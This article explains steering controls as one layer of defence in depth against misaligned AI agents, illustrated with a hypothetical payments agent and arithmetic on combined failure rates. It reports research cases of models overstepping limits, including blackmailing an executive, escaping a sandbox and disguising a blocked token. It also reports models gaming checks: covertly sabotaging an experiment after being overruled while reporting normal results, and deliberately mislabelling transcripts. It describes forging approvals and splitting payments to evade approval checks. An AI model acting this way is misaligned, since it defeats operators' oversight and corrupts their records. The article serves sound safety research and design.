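# Steering controls as one layer of defence in depth for AI agents

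## AI agents, misalignment and the idea of layered safeguards

A steering control makes a safe action more available or more attractive to an AI agent while the agent is running. For example, it might give the agent a way to report a conflict to someone who can settle it. It neither retrains the model nor blocks the harmful action. Its proponents present it as one layer of "defence in depth", an engineering approach that places several safeguards between a hazard and the harm, so that the failure of one safeguard alone does not lead to harm. The value of a steering control therefore depends on what the other layers do and what kind of harm they are meant to stop.

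An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as e-mail, code or payments. With a chatbot, a person decides what to do with the text it returns, but an agent reads the result of each step, then chooses and carries out the next, often without anyone checking in between. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, agents pose an added danger because people have less opportunity to step in before a failure does damage.

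### Harm without an attacker

Suppose a company gives an agent access to its accounts mailbox and bank. The agent matches suppliers' invoices to orders and pays them, and its instructions tell it to keep every supplier paid on time. One afternoon, a supplier writes that it will stop deliveries that night unless it receives 40,000 euros. A payment of that size needs the finance director's approval, and she is on a flight. The agent can let the deadline pass. It can also forge her approval, because her old approvals are in the mailbox and the payment system checks only that an approval exists. Or it can send eight payments of 5,000 euros, each too small to need approval. The invoice is genuine, the instruction is harmless, the company gave the agent every password it uses, and nobody has hacked the company.

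Security specialists know this problem from human staff and call it insider risk. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum on AI in US government agencies, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) define it as authorised access combined with a damaging action, whether or not the insider intends harm. An AI model can meet both conditions. They also call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind, but their evidence does not support so strong a claim. Much of it comes from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and they caution that such behaviour may not carry over to deployment.

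An AI agent is misaligned when it acts on aims or dispositions that its developer or user did not intend. Definitions differ over whether the model has to know what it is doing. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) counts only harm that the system causes knowingly and against the developer's intent, though its sense of "knowingly" includes a bias that training has made instinctive. It classes other harm as mistakes. By this definition, an agent that forges the director's approval is misaligned, while one that pays an invoice twice because the supplier sent two copies has made a mistake. Bengio and colleagues do not make this distinction and describe misalignment as a propensity to act in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. The distinction is useful for steering because a steering control works on a choice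 between actions, and an agent that does not register the harm has no particular reason to choose the safe action.

The best-known demonstration of such behaviour is a contrived simulation. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) gave 16 models from several developers the role of an e-mail agent at a fictional company, free to send messages without human approval. The agent's instructions set it a goal that the company was abandoning. It could learn from the company's e-mails that an executive planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and GPT-4o in 15%. Llama 4 Maverick never did so with the original prompt, but did in 12% of runs after a small addition to it. No model misbehaved when there was neither a conflict of goals nor a threat of replacement.

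The researchers had also blocked the ethical alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that the chief executive and the board could not be reached, and that his likely successors agreed with him. Anthropic reports that the models preferred ethical routes to their goals when these were available, and the case for steering relies heavily on that observation.

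Those percentages describe old models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) dates the study to the period when Claude 4 was Anthropic's frontier family, and several generations have followed. Newer models still misbehave in other ways. A July 2026 entry on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* presents case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels for AI monitoring and coached whistleblowers. Case studies show that such behaviour can happen but don't measure how often it does. Still, fraud and false monitoring labels are much closer to a payments agent's work than blackmail is.

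In 2025 Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real deployments. A year later developers were reporting unwanted actions by their own models on real systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal evaluation in which a model worked on a public benchmark for training small language models. Its instructions allowed it to post results only to Slack, the chat service the company uses, but the benchmark's rules asked for a submission on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the closed-off computing environment that should have kept it from outside systems), then followed the benchmark's rules. On another task, a scanner blocked the model because it detected an access token. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them and reassembled them while its program ran,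 much as an agent might make eight small payments in place of one large one.

### Four kinds of safeguard

Training comes first, before the company has bought anything. The developer adjusts the model, for example by rewarding it in many practice cases for leaving an invoice unpaid when the approval is missing. Other safeguards are needed mainly because training does not always work. Bengio and colleagues call the human feedback behind most such training a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour, and Anthropic concluded from its blackmail experiments that the safety training of the time did not reliably prevent agentic misalignment. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and trained them specifically to counter this.

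Steering changes the situation in which the model acts, without changing the model itself. The company might add to the agent's instructions an address for urgent conflicts, with a promise that the deputy finance director will answer within the hour. The research group Wiser Human has tested this kind of control, called an escalation channel, in the blackmail scenario. The agent can still forge the approval or split the payment, but it now also has a legitimate way to try to get the supplier paid that night. A bare instruction not to forge approvals would also count as steering, but it would not be very dependable, because models in Anthropic's simulations often disobeyed direct commands not to engage in the harmful behaviour.

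Monitoring checks what the agent does or proposes to do, and raises an alarm or stops it. A second language model (an LLM judge) could compare each proposed payment with the email that led to it and hold back any payment based on an approval the director did not send. How well this works depends heavily on how much the monitor reviews at once, because eight payments of 5,000 euros can each look innocent on their own. OpenAI encountered this problem with its token-splitting model and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user.

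Containment and access limits restrict what the agent can do, whatever it tries to do. The bank can cap the agent's total payments at 5,000 euros a day, and the company can keep approvals in a system to which the agent cannot write. These limits work without anyone having to judge the agent's reasons, but they make the agent less useful. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot always sandbox a system that has to act directly in the world. A payments agent, for example, is useless if it cannot make payments. Containment can also have gaps, as the upload to GitHub showed.

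These kinds overlap. For instance, Shah and colleagues propose that developers train models to check with the user before any important and irreversible action. This is a training measure, but an escalation channel relies on the habit it teaches, and the habit helps only if somebody is there to answer.

### Defence in depth

The phrase "defence in depth" comes from military planning. A defender arranges several positions one behind another instead of relying on a single front line, so an attacker who breaks through the first has spent time and strength before reaching the next. Nuclear engineers adopted the same approach to guard against human error and mechanical failure. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) uses the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's definition, which calls for multiple independent and redundant layers, so that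 "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon", and for key safety functions that are both redundant and diverse.

That definition combines three properties that people often confuse. Independence means that the failure of one layer does not make the failure of another more likely. Redundancy means having a second copy of the same safeguard. Diversity means using a different mechanism for the same purpose.

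The payments agent shows how adding a copy of a safeguard differs from adding another kind of safeguard. A second copy of the LLM judge protects the company if the first one crashes, but it offers little protection against a convincing forged approval, because a message that gets past the judge will very probably get past the copy too. The bank's daily cap does not depend on the message, so it applies however convincing the forgery is. Using different mechanisms usually makes safeguards somewhat more independent, but does not guarantee it. If one settings file controls both the judge and the cap, a single bad edit switches off both.

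In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft made two more ineffective, and only a low-voltage switch held. Ee and colleagues present the episode as a warning against relying on one layer or even a handful. It is equally a reason not to judge safety by the number of layers, because a single accident disabled three of the four.

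James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error and industrial accidents, gave the idea its best-known image in the 1990s, the Swiss cheese model. Each safeguard is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes come from slips by people on the spot, while others are latent flaws that designers and managers introduced long before and that may go unnoticed for years. The aviation safety field adopted the model, and Bengio and colleagues include a version of it for AI. The model does not show how likely the holes are to line up. If they are randomly placed, the layers' failure rates multiply and the combined rate drops quickly, but if they all have the same cause, another layer adds little protection.

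### Who describes AI safety this way, and against what

Bengio and colleagues give the broadest endorsement. They define defence in depth as "multiple layers of independent safeguards", some of which remain in place when one fails, and compare it to combining vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which is fully effective alone. The layers are technical, organisational and societal, and include controls on the reagents needed for a biological attack. They expect the approach to help mainly with accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and less with risks that spread through society. However, their definition requires independence, so real safeguards provide this protection only if they are independent of each other. They also list the limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses as a key challenge for policymakers.

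Their example of layering in current systems is a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and content monitors. This mostly guards against a person who wants something harmful from the model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* has the same focus. It describes a team that works "across multiple layers", from usage policies through training to real-time enforcement, to identify misuse and respond to threats.

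Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse, where the adversary is the user, from misalignment, where the adversary is the AI system. Their defence against misuse combines a model trained to refuse harmful requests with monitoring and restrictions on who gets access. For misalignment, they want developers to train an aligned model, but to assume that this may have failed and treat the system like an untrusted insider, with access control, logging, sandboxing and monitors. They use the term defence in depth for both. They describe the approach as a research agenda with many open problems, so it shows what Google DeepMind thinks is necessary but is not evidence that the measures work.

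OpenAI and Anthropic turned their attention to the second threat in the summer of 2026, after trouble with their own models. OpenAI paused internal access to its long-running model and rebuilt the safety system "around defense in depth and trajectory-level monitoring". When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. At Anthropic, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards for evaluation purposes, and a misconfiguration in an outside evaluator's environment had given them internet access. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the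 environment, when it needed several.

Safeguards against misuse can miss a misaligned agent because they examine the person using it. A filter checks the request for signs of bad intent, and an access check verifies who is making it. At the company with the payments agent, the user is honest and the request is reasonable, so these safeguards would find nothing wrong. A product could have four good layers against malicious users and none against an agent that forges an approval to make a payment on time, and its maker could still truthfully describe it as defended in depth.

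Steering has no clear place in these schemes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names monitoring, alignment and containment as the safeguards to strengthen, and Bengio and colleagues' table of technical safeguards has no entry for steering. Anthropic comes closest to including it. It lists explicit boundaries in the prompt among the layers it should have had. It also now asks outside evaluators to confirm that every task has a solution before they set it, because agents with no legitimate way to complete a task often look for other ways. This check is effectively a form of steering, although Anthropic does not call it that.

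## What steering controls are and what they have been shown to do

A steering control makes a running agent more likely to choose a safe action, without retraining the agent or blocking the harmful action. It changes only how likely each action is, so the agent can still do everything it could do before.

### Borderline cases

Suppose the company with the payments agent adds a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before any task) forbidding it to forge approvals. This line is a steering control because it leaves the agent able to forge them. The old approvals are still in the mailbox, and the payment system still accepts a forgery. In Anthropic's 2025 simulations, three short prohibitions of this kind, including one against using personal affairs as leverage, cut blackmail by Claude Opus 4 from 96% of runs to 37%, but cut its leaking of confidential documents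 only from 96% to 75%.

Warning an agent that it is being watched is a steering control, while actually watching it is monitoring. Monitoring works even if the agent doesn't know about it, and the warning, if it works at all, doesn't depend on anyone watching. A company that gives the warning but never reviews a payment therefore has only one layer of defence, though its documentation will probably count two.

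Permissions are harder to classify, because whether a measure blocks or steers depends on which act one has in mind. Suppose the bank rejects any payment above 5,000 euros that lacks a genuine approval. This is containment for a single payment of 40,000 euros, but only an obstacle to getting that sum to the supplier, because the agent can still make eight payments of 5,000 euros. Blocking one act can also push an agent towards a worse one. When OpenAI's scanner stopped a model from using an access token, the model disguised the token.

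An escalation channel that nobody reads still works as a steering control for as long as the agent expects an answer. An agent that needs an approval writes to the deputy finance director instead of forging one, which prevents fraud that day. But without the approval, the supplier still stops its deliveries. If the agent keeps a record of its work, it will see that its last message went unanswered, and the channel will give it much less reason not to forge an approval next time.

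Steering controls take three forms. The first changes the agent's situation. For example, an escalation channel gives the agent a new option, and a compliance notice reminds it when it is making a decision that a rule applies and that someone checks. The second is instructions, which tell the agent what to do or avoid. The third is activation steering, which alters the model's internal numerical states while it runs. A company that rents a model through a provider can usually write instructions and set up an escalation address for urgent conflicts, but activation steering requires access to the model's internals.

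Describing a situation to a language model is only slightly different from instructing it, because both reach the model as text. Unlike an instruction, though, a description of a channel can be false. "Do not forge approvals" is a command, whereas "the deputy director answers within the hour" is a claim about the company, and someone has to make it true.

### A theory borrowed from crime prevention

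The idea of escalation channels comes from how organisations manage human insiders. Wiser Human observes that even trusted employees face pressures and conflicts that tempt them to misuse their access. Well-designed organisations therefore offer grievance procedures and escalation routes, so that people under pressure have a constructive way to respond.

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, argue more generally that personnel security has lessons for AI. They report that most known human insiders turned after joining the organisation, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. This favours measures that act during employment, because screening before hiring cannot catch a motive that develops later. But they also concede that many personnel-security practices have "only a limited basis in empirical evidence". The evidence that escalation routes work on people is thin, and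 even good evidence would not settle whether they work on models.

Other writers who use the insider analogy leave this part out. Pistillo and colleagues say the established measures for human staff include engaging with people who seem to be on the path to a damaging act. Their minimum programme for AI models consists of adversarial testing, monitoring and control measures, and has no counterpart to that engagement. An escalation channel would be the nearest equivalent.

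Wiser Human also draw on Situational Crime Prevention, a school of criminology that treats a crime as a choice made in a particular setting and tries to change the setting instead of the offender. It addresses five things: the effort an act takes, its risk, its reward, the provocations that lead up to it and the excuses that make it seem acceptable. The payments company could raise the effort by moving old approvals out of the mailbox, and the risk by announcing that staff review every approval the same evening. It could reduce the reward by recalling unconfirmed payments the next morning. The agent is provoked by the order to keep every supplier paid on time, combined with a deadline that night, so the company could soften the order. A compliance notice beside the payment form removes the excuse that the rule is unclear.

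Some of Anthropic's results fit this scheme, although its researchers did not design the experiments to test it. The goal in the system prompt acted much like a provocation. Claude Opus 4 leaked documents in 84% of runs when its goal was to promote individual autonomy, and in 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first. Models also produced excuses. One made up a rule that its ethical framework allowed self-preservation when this served the company, and DeepSeek-R1 justified a breach of confidentiality on grounds of national security. However, a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its action, so these passages are weak evidence about motives.

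### A worked example

An escalation channel works by giving the agent another option to compare with the harmful act, without making that act harder, riskier or less rewarding. For example, an agent that faces replacement, as in the blackmail scenario, might be able to blackmail the executive, escalate or do nothing. All the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose success is worth *V* = 100 points to the agent. Each option scores *pV* − *c*, where *p* is its chance of success and *c* is its penalty. Blackmail has a 0.6 chance of success and a penalty of 35, which covers both the danger of exposure and any aversion to harm the model learned in training, so it scores 60 − 35 = 25. Escalation has a penalty of only 2, but nobody is reachable, so its chance of success is 0.05 and it scores 5 − 2 = 3. Inaction scores 0.

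An agent that always took the highest-scoring option would blackmail every time. Real models' choices vary from run to run, and a common way to represent this is to make each option's probability exp(score/10) divided by the sum of that quantity over all options. The 10 sets how strongly the agent favours higher scores. The company now adds an escalation channel that the agent believes has a 0.4 chance of saving its goal, which raises the score for escalation to 38. It then adds a compliance notice that raises the penalty for blackmail from 35 to 50.

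| Option | No channel | Channel | Channel and notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 25 (84% of runs) | 25 (21%) | 10 (6%) |
| Escalation | 3 (9%) | 38 (77%) | 38 (92%) |
| Inaction | 0 (7%) | 0 (2%) | 0 (2%) |

The channel cuts blackmail from 84% to 21% of runs while leaving blackmail as attractive as before. The notice alone would cut the rate only to 54%, because the agent would still have no good alternative to blackmail.

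The example also shows two ways to lose the benefit. Escalation beats blackmail only while the agent puts the channel's chance of success above 27%, so a few ignored messages could reverse the ranking. Higher stakes can also reverse it. If *V* doubles to 200, blackmail scores 85 and escalation 78, because doubling *V* adds more to the score of the option more likely to succeed, while the other terms stay the same. A channel that works for a disputed invoice may therefore fail when the agent's whole task depends on the outcome.

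### Blackmail with a way out

Anthropic's scenario closely resembles this example. In an early demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 played an e-mail agent called Alex with seven minutes left before its replacement. It listed five options with their advantages and drawbacks. It wrote that accepting the shutdown would fail its mission and that a polite request to talk was professional but unlikely to work in the time left, and it chose blackmail. For the main experiment, the researchers gave 16 models the same material as text and ran each model 100 times. They had repeatedly rewritten the prompts to make harmful behaviour by Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4 more likely, so the blackmail rates do not estimate how often agents blackmail people in ordinary work.

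The pressure that triggered blackmail differed between models. When the researchers removed the goal conflict and left only the threat of replacement, Opus 4 still blackmailed in 86% of runs, but GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80% to about zero. Removing one pressure may therefore work on one model and have little effect on another.

Anthropic published the scenario's code, and Wiser Human used it to test steering controls on ten models. They added escalation channels and compliance cues of the kind that insider-risk programmes use, without retraining the models. Across the ten models, blackmail fell from 38.7% of runs to 0.85% with the most effective measure. They report that the key findings held for every model. They also expect such measures to leave monitors with fewer harmful actions to catch.

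This is a 98% reduction, compared with 61% for Anthropic's prohibitions on Opus 4. The percentages come from different sets of models, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with the worked example, where an agent with somewhere to take its problem is easier to steer than one given only prohibitions.

Part of the result follows from how Anthropic built the scenario, though. An escalation channel restores the kind of legitimate route that Anthropic's researchers had closed off, and they had already seen models prefer such routes. Wiser Human went further by showing that this preference holds across ten models and that an easily added measure can satisfy it. The result does not show how much a formal channel helps when the agent can already write to a sensible colleague.

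The safe alternative was also easy to see, because the scenario contains one dramatic conflict and the channel addresses it directly. An agent that splits an invoice into eight payments may never register a conflict, and so would have no reason to use the channel. A single decision under a deadline is also a poor guide to tasks that last for days, as Wiser Human acknowledge. They worry that agents on longer tasks might quietly shape their surroundings, for instance by using an escalation channel selectively to discredit people who could later limit their autonomy.

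### The models of 2026

Kutasov and colleagues report that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this evaluation, meaning that it never blackmailed anyone, and they credit changes in training. Their figures cover only Anthropic's models, which may have improved partly because they recognise the test. Anthropic left full results out of Haiku 4.5's system card for this reason, according to a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes.

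A steering control cannot improve on a score of zero, so the original scenario can no longer show whether escalation channels help these models. Success on that scenario also may not carry over to other situations. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar artificial dilemmas, but misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models in situations very different from that training. A steering control that developers tune on one scenario could likewise work poorly in others.

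Newer scenarios show what can happen when a model has a channel for raising objections but is overruled. In one from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent in a fictional project at Google DeepMind. It objected twice to an experiment that it believed would remove a model's ability to withdraw consent. The project lead restricted its posting rights and told it that the decision was final. Gemini then replaced a file's contents with zeros so that the experiment would run but have no effect, and reported a normal result. It intervened without authorisation in 19 of 20 runs and hid the intervention in 11. Of the eleven other models, ten never intervened covertly and one did so once.

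In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 was an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic and had seen internal escalation work twice. It raised a third concern, about a misleading safety claim, with the company's leadership, who reviewed it and told the model they were confident in the result. The model accepted this at first. Then the product launched, a colleague resigned and the evidence disappeared. The model tried to e-mail outside auditors and, when that failed, helped a junior employee post a question about the test behind the claim in a chat channel shared with researchers at other labs. Lynch and colleagues found these cases by searching for failures. In both, the model failed after someone had listened to its objection and disagreed. Deployers cannot avoid such disagreements, because some of an agent's objections will be wrong.

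The same researchers ran a more controlled experiment that comes close to a test of steering. They asked models to act as LLM judges and label transcripts in which another model had refused its operator's instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". The researchers told the models that transcripts with this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models. In 90 calls per model, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 82.2% and Opus 4.8 74.4%. When the models were also allowed to decline to label, the rate of wrong labels fell to 4.4% for Mythos Preview, 26.7% for Sonnet 4.6 and 16.7% for Opus 4.8.

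This drop resembles the one Wiser Human found, but in newer models and on a task that resembles real work. However, with the extra option, the Claude judges mostly declined and never gave the correct label, so the option prevented false records but didn't produce true ones. An instruction that defined the two labels more strictly, with no third answer, worked about as well. Wrong labels from Mythos Preview fell to 6.7%, although it often refused to label at all, and Opus 4.8 gave the correct label in 92.2% of calls. For a model that is exploiting a vague rule, a clearer rule may help more than an option to decline.

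### Weighing options or following a cue

All these experiments change the text given to a model, and a model could respond to that text without weighing anything. If a prompt describes an escalation address, a natural continuation is that someone uses it. Anthropic concedes that something similar may have made blackmail more frequent in its experiment, because its prompts placed the affair right beside the threat of replacement. This may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which the model treats a prominent detail as one it is meant to use. If so, the escalation address in Wiser Human's prompts was another such detail. Martin and Mercer similarly think that apparent deceit by language models may come from probabilistic reasoning applied to ambiguous prompts.

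The best design for the notice and the channel depends on which explanation is right. If the model follows a cue, the wording and position of the notice matter most, a channel nobody reads works as well as one that staff monitor, and the effect probably fades once hours of other material separate the cue from the decision. If the model weighs its options, the channel has to be credible and remain so when the stakes rise.

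Some evidence suggests that models do more than follow cues. Opus 4 still blackmailed in 37% of runs when the prompt contained a prohibition, which is about as plain a cue as a prompt can contain. In the labelling experiment, Lynch and colleagues kept the transcripts fixed but reversed the consequence, so that a "compliant" label would count against a transcript in training. Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 16.7%, as one would expect of a model that responds to the consequences of its answer. The sentence stating the consequence is also a cue, so this does not settle the matter. A sharper test would keep the wording of a channel fixed and vary only the evidence that anyone answers it. Until someone has run that test on the model being deployed, a deployer would be wise to staff the channel and place it where the agent will see it.

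### Activation steering

Activation steering acts on a language model's internal computations rather than its prompt. As the model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list through a stack of layers that each update it. To steer the model, researchers collect pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as an honest and a dishonest answer to the same question. They record the activations at one layer for both texts, subtract one from the other and average the differences over all pairs to get a steering vector *s*. While the model runs, they replace the activations *h* at that layer with *h* + *λs*, where *λ* sets the strength. A negative *λ* steers the model in the opposite direction.

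This method can change behaviour in the blackmail scenario itself. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) derived vectors for 171 emotion words from stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written, then steered an early, unreleased version of that model. Without steering, this version blackmailed in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. The "desperate" vector also became more active as the model reasoned about how few minutes it had left, which suggests that a channel with a guaranteed pause might act on the same internal state.

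Other vectors behaved less predictably. Moderate steering toward "anger" increased blackmail, but at high strengths the model instead exposed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Measuring only blackmail would make this look like an improvement, although the executive was no better off. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail, perhaps because it made the model less hesitant.

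Steering can work on average and still move a model the wrong way on many individual questions. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested the averaging method on Llama-2-7B chat with 36 multiple-choice datasets, each covering one behaviour. They built each vector from 250 examples, tried seven ways of writing the prompts and measured the result on 500 other questions. For each question they compared how strongly the model favoured the answer that matched the behaviour, with and without steering. Every type of prompt produced a shift in the intended direction on average, but the model moved the wrong way on about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. A wrong-way shift makes the desired answer less likely without necessarily changing which answer the model gives.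 Still, a control that pushes the model towards the harmful option in about a third of cases would be a questionable safeguard for a payment system.

Braun and colleagues could partly predict which behaviours would respond to steering. Steering worked better when the differences between paired texts pointed in roughly the same direction, so that their average described them well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and traces the unreliability mainly to inconsistent direction rather than inconsistent size. Developers can therefore check before deployment whether a behaviour is likely to respond, but the check doesn't help if the behaviour they most want to control has no single direction.

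Steering strength is also difficult to set. Several studies cited in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) found that a fixed strength steers some inputs too little and others too much. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cites other studies in which steering's effectiveness varied with the concept, prompt template, dataset and layer, and declined when inputs differed from the training examples. An agent on a long task constantly encounters such inputs. Steering can also weaken a model's other safety behaviour, according to *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026).

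The averaging method is one of the simplest, and newer methods learn their interventions by optimisation. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, with prompting and fine-tuning (further training) as baselines. The study used 500 concepts, and GPT-4o-mini scored how clearly each response expressed the intended one on a scale from 0 to 2. It also measured fluency, knowledge, mathematics, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), bias and truthfulness. No activation method on either model expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without causing more damage overall. One of the learned methods raised the concept score on the larger model by 1.30 points, with an average normalised loss of 0.12 on the other measures. Stronger steering generally increased both the concept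 score and the damage. When the questions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, the intended effect often persisted, but side effects grew, mostly because answers became less relevant and less fluent.

These results favour prompting over activation steering for most deployers, who can also write a prompt more easily. The comparison is limited, because Yang and colleagues tested whether a response expresses a concept, which is very different from testing whether an agent forges an approval under pressure. Both Gemma-2 models are also small and date from 2024. Activation steering still lets its operator adjust the strength continuously and reach stronger effects than a prompt gives. It also does not depend on the model following written instructions, which could matter for an agent that has already disregarded one.

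## How the failure rates of layers combine

A safeguard that fails to stop one harmful act in ten has a miss rate of 10%. Suppose a company layers ten such safeguards, and their misses are independent. All ten then miss the same act one time in ten billion (0.1 to the tenth power). If the ten safeguards instead all miss the same acts, they fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add nothing. Testing the safeguards one at a time would not distinguish these cases, because each safeguard has the same miss rate in both. The cases differ in their joint miss rate, the share of harmful acts that every safeguard fails to stop.

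### The multiplication rule

Multiplying miss rates gives the correct joint miss rate only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the LLM judge and the bank's cap each miss 10% of improper payments. For the joint rate to be 1%, the cap has to catch 90% of the payments the judge misses, not just 90% of improper payments overall.

The rule also requires miss rates for the particular harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) gives an invented example of an AI assistant at an insurance company. Some users type text meant to override the assistant's instructions. The model refuses 60% of these attempts, a filter on incoming requests catches 70% and a filter on answers catches 50%, so 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%, get through. If an attacker hides the text in a document that the assistant later retrieves, the incoming filter is almost useless and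 42% get past the same three layers. If users ask for files they aren't allowed to see, all three layers let every request through, and only access control on the files helps.

At the company with the payments agent, a filter that looks for bad intent in users' requests misses 100% of the approvals that the agent forges on its own initiative. Multiplying by 1 leaves the combined miss rate unchanged, so this layer should not count towards the total. The filter still has a downside, because filters also block legitimate requests (4.9% of them for the two filters in the insurance example).

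### Steering reduces the demand on later layers

Reliability engineers distinguish between a safety system's demand rate, which is how often it has to act, and its probability of failure on demand, which is how likely it is to fail when it has to act. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) uses the second measure. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain, for example, had a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. The expected number of accidents is the number of demands multiplied by this probability, so a plant that needs an emergency shutdown half as often can expect half as many accidents with the same shutdown system.

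A steering control reduces the number of harmful attempts an agent makes, and therefore the demand rate on every layer behind it, whereas a second detector only catches more of those attempts. For example, suppose an agent faces 10,000 stressful situations and attempts blackmail at the rates found in Wiser Human's tests, 38.7% without steering and 0.85% with it. The other figures in this example are invented. Without steering, the agent makes 3,870 attempts, and a monitor that misses 10% lets 387 through. With steering, it makes 85 attempts, and the same monitor lets 8.5 through on average. Adding a second monitor instead of steering would let 38.7 through if it also missed 10%, independently of the first, and it would have to miss only 2.2% to match steering.

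This calculation assumes that the monitor misses the same share of attempts in both cases, which is unlikely. Steering probably works best on agents that notice a conflict and look for a way out. The remaining attempts may come disproportionately from agents that noticed no conflict or had already decided to conceal their actions, and both may be harder for a monitor to detect. If this selection effect causes the monitor to miss half of the remaining 85 attempts, 42.5 get through. That is five times as many as the simple calculation predicts, but still 89% fewer than without steering.

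However strong the selection effect is, it cannot cancel the gain here. Even if the monitor missed all 85 remaining attempts, fewer would get through than the 387 it would miss out of the original 3,870. More generally, if steering prevents some attempts and changes nothing else, the number that get past the monitor can only stay the same or fall.

A weaker control that halved the number of attempts might not reduce harm at all, because the attempts it removed might all be ones that the monitor would have caught anyway. In the example, steering removes 3,785 attempts. The monitor would have caught at most 3,483 of them, so at least 302 would otherwise have succeeded. Steering is therefore certain to reduce harm when the share of attempts that remain (2.2% here) is smaller than the monitor's original miss rate (10%).

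The argument fails if steering creates harmful acts that would not otherwise have happened. An agent might use an escalation channel to discredit a manager, or raise an objection, be overruled and then secretly sabotage the work. If the monitor misses half of the remaining attempts, it would take about 345 new undetected acts to cancel the gain. A deployer who counts only blackmail or forged approvals would miss these acts, even in such large numbers.

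Effective steering can also make the monitor less effective. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the situations in which the agent does nothing harmful. It raises 3,483 true alarms and about 61 false ones without steering, but about 77 true alarms and 99 false ones with it. Staff who find that most alarms are false may stop reading them carefully, or the company may loosen the monitor's settings. At most 85 harmful acts can still get through in these 10,000 situations, but the monitor is probably also used to catch other harms that steering does not reduce, and more of those will now get through.

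Retraining the monitor on the attempts that survive steering carries a similar risk. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, retrained a neural network that sorted network traffic into clean sessions and attacks. Its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but of the 170,603 test sessions, it misclassified 784 that it had previously classified correctly. They warn that an improved component may no longer compensate for another component's failures. They had not observed this but could not rule it out.

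### Measuring how far two layers overlap

For two layers that examine the same cases, the joint miss rate follows exactly from the two miss rates and the correlation between the layers' failures. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply the formula to filters and other defences around a language model:

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + φ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

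Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the miss rates of the two layers, and φ is the correlation between whether the first layer misses a case and whether the second does. φ is 1 if both layers miss exactly the same cases, 0 if their misses are unrelated, and negative if a miss by one makes a miss by the other less likely.

When both miss rates are 10%, the first term is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09. With φ = 0, the joint miss rate is 1%. With φ = 0.43, it is 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.09, or about 4.9%. Of 10,000 harmful attempts, 1,000 get past the first layer. An independent second layer would let 100 of these through, but the correlated one lets through 487. The correlation therefore raises the second layer's miss rate on the attempts that reach it from 10% to about 49%. The second layer still stops about half of them, and as Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, a second layer helps whenever it blocks anything that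 the first admits.

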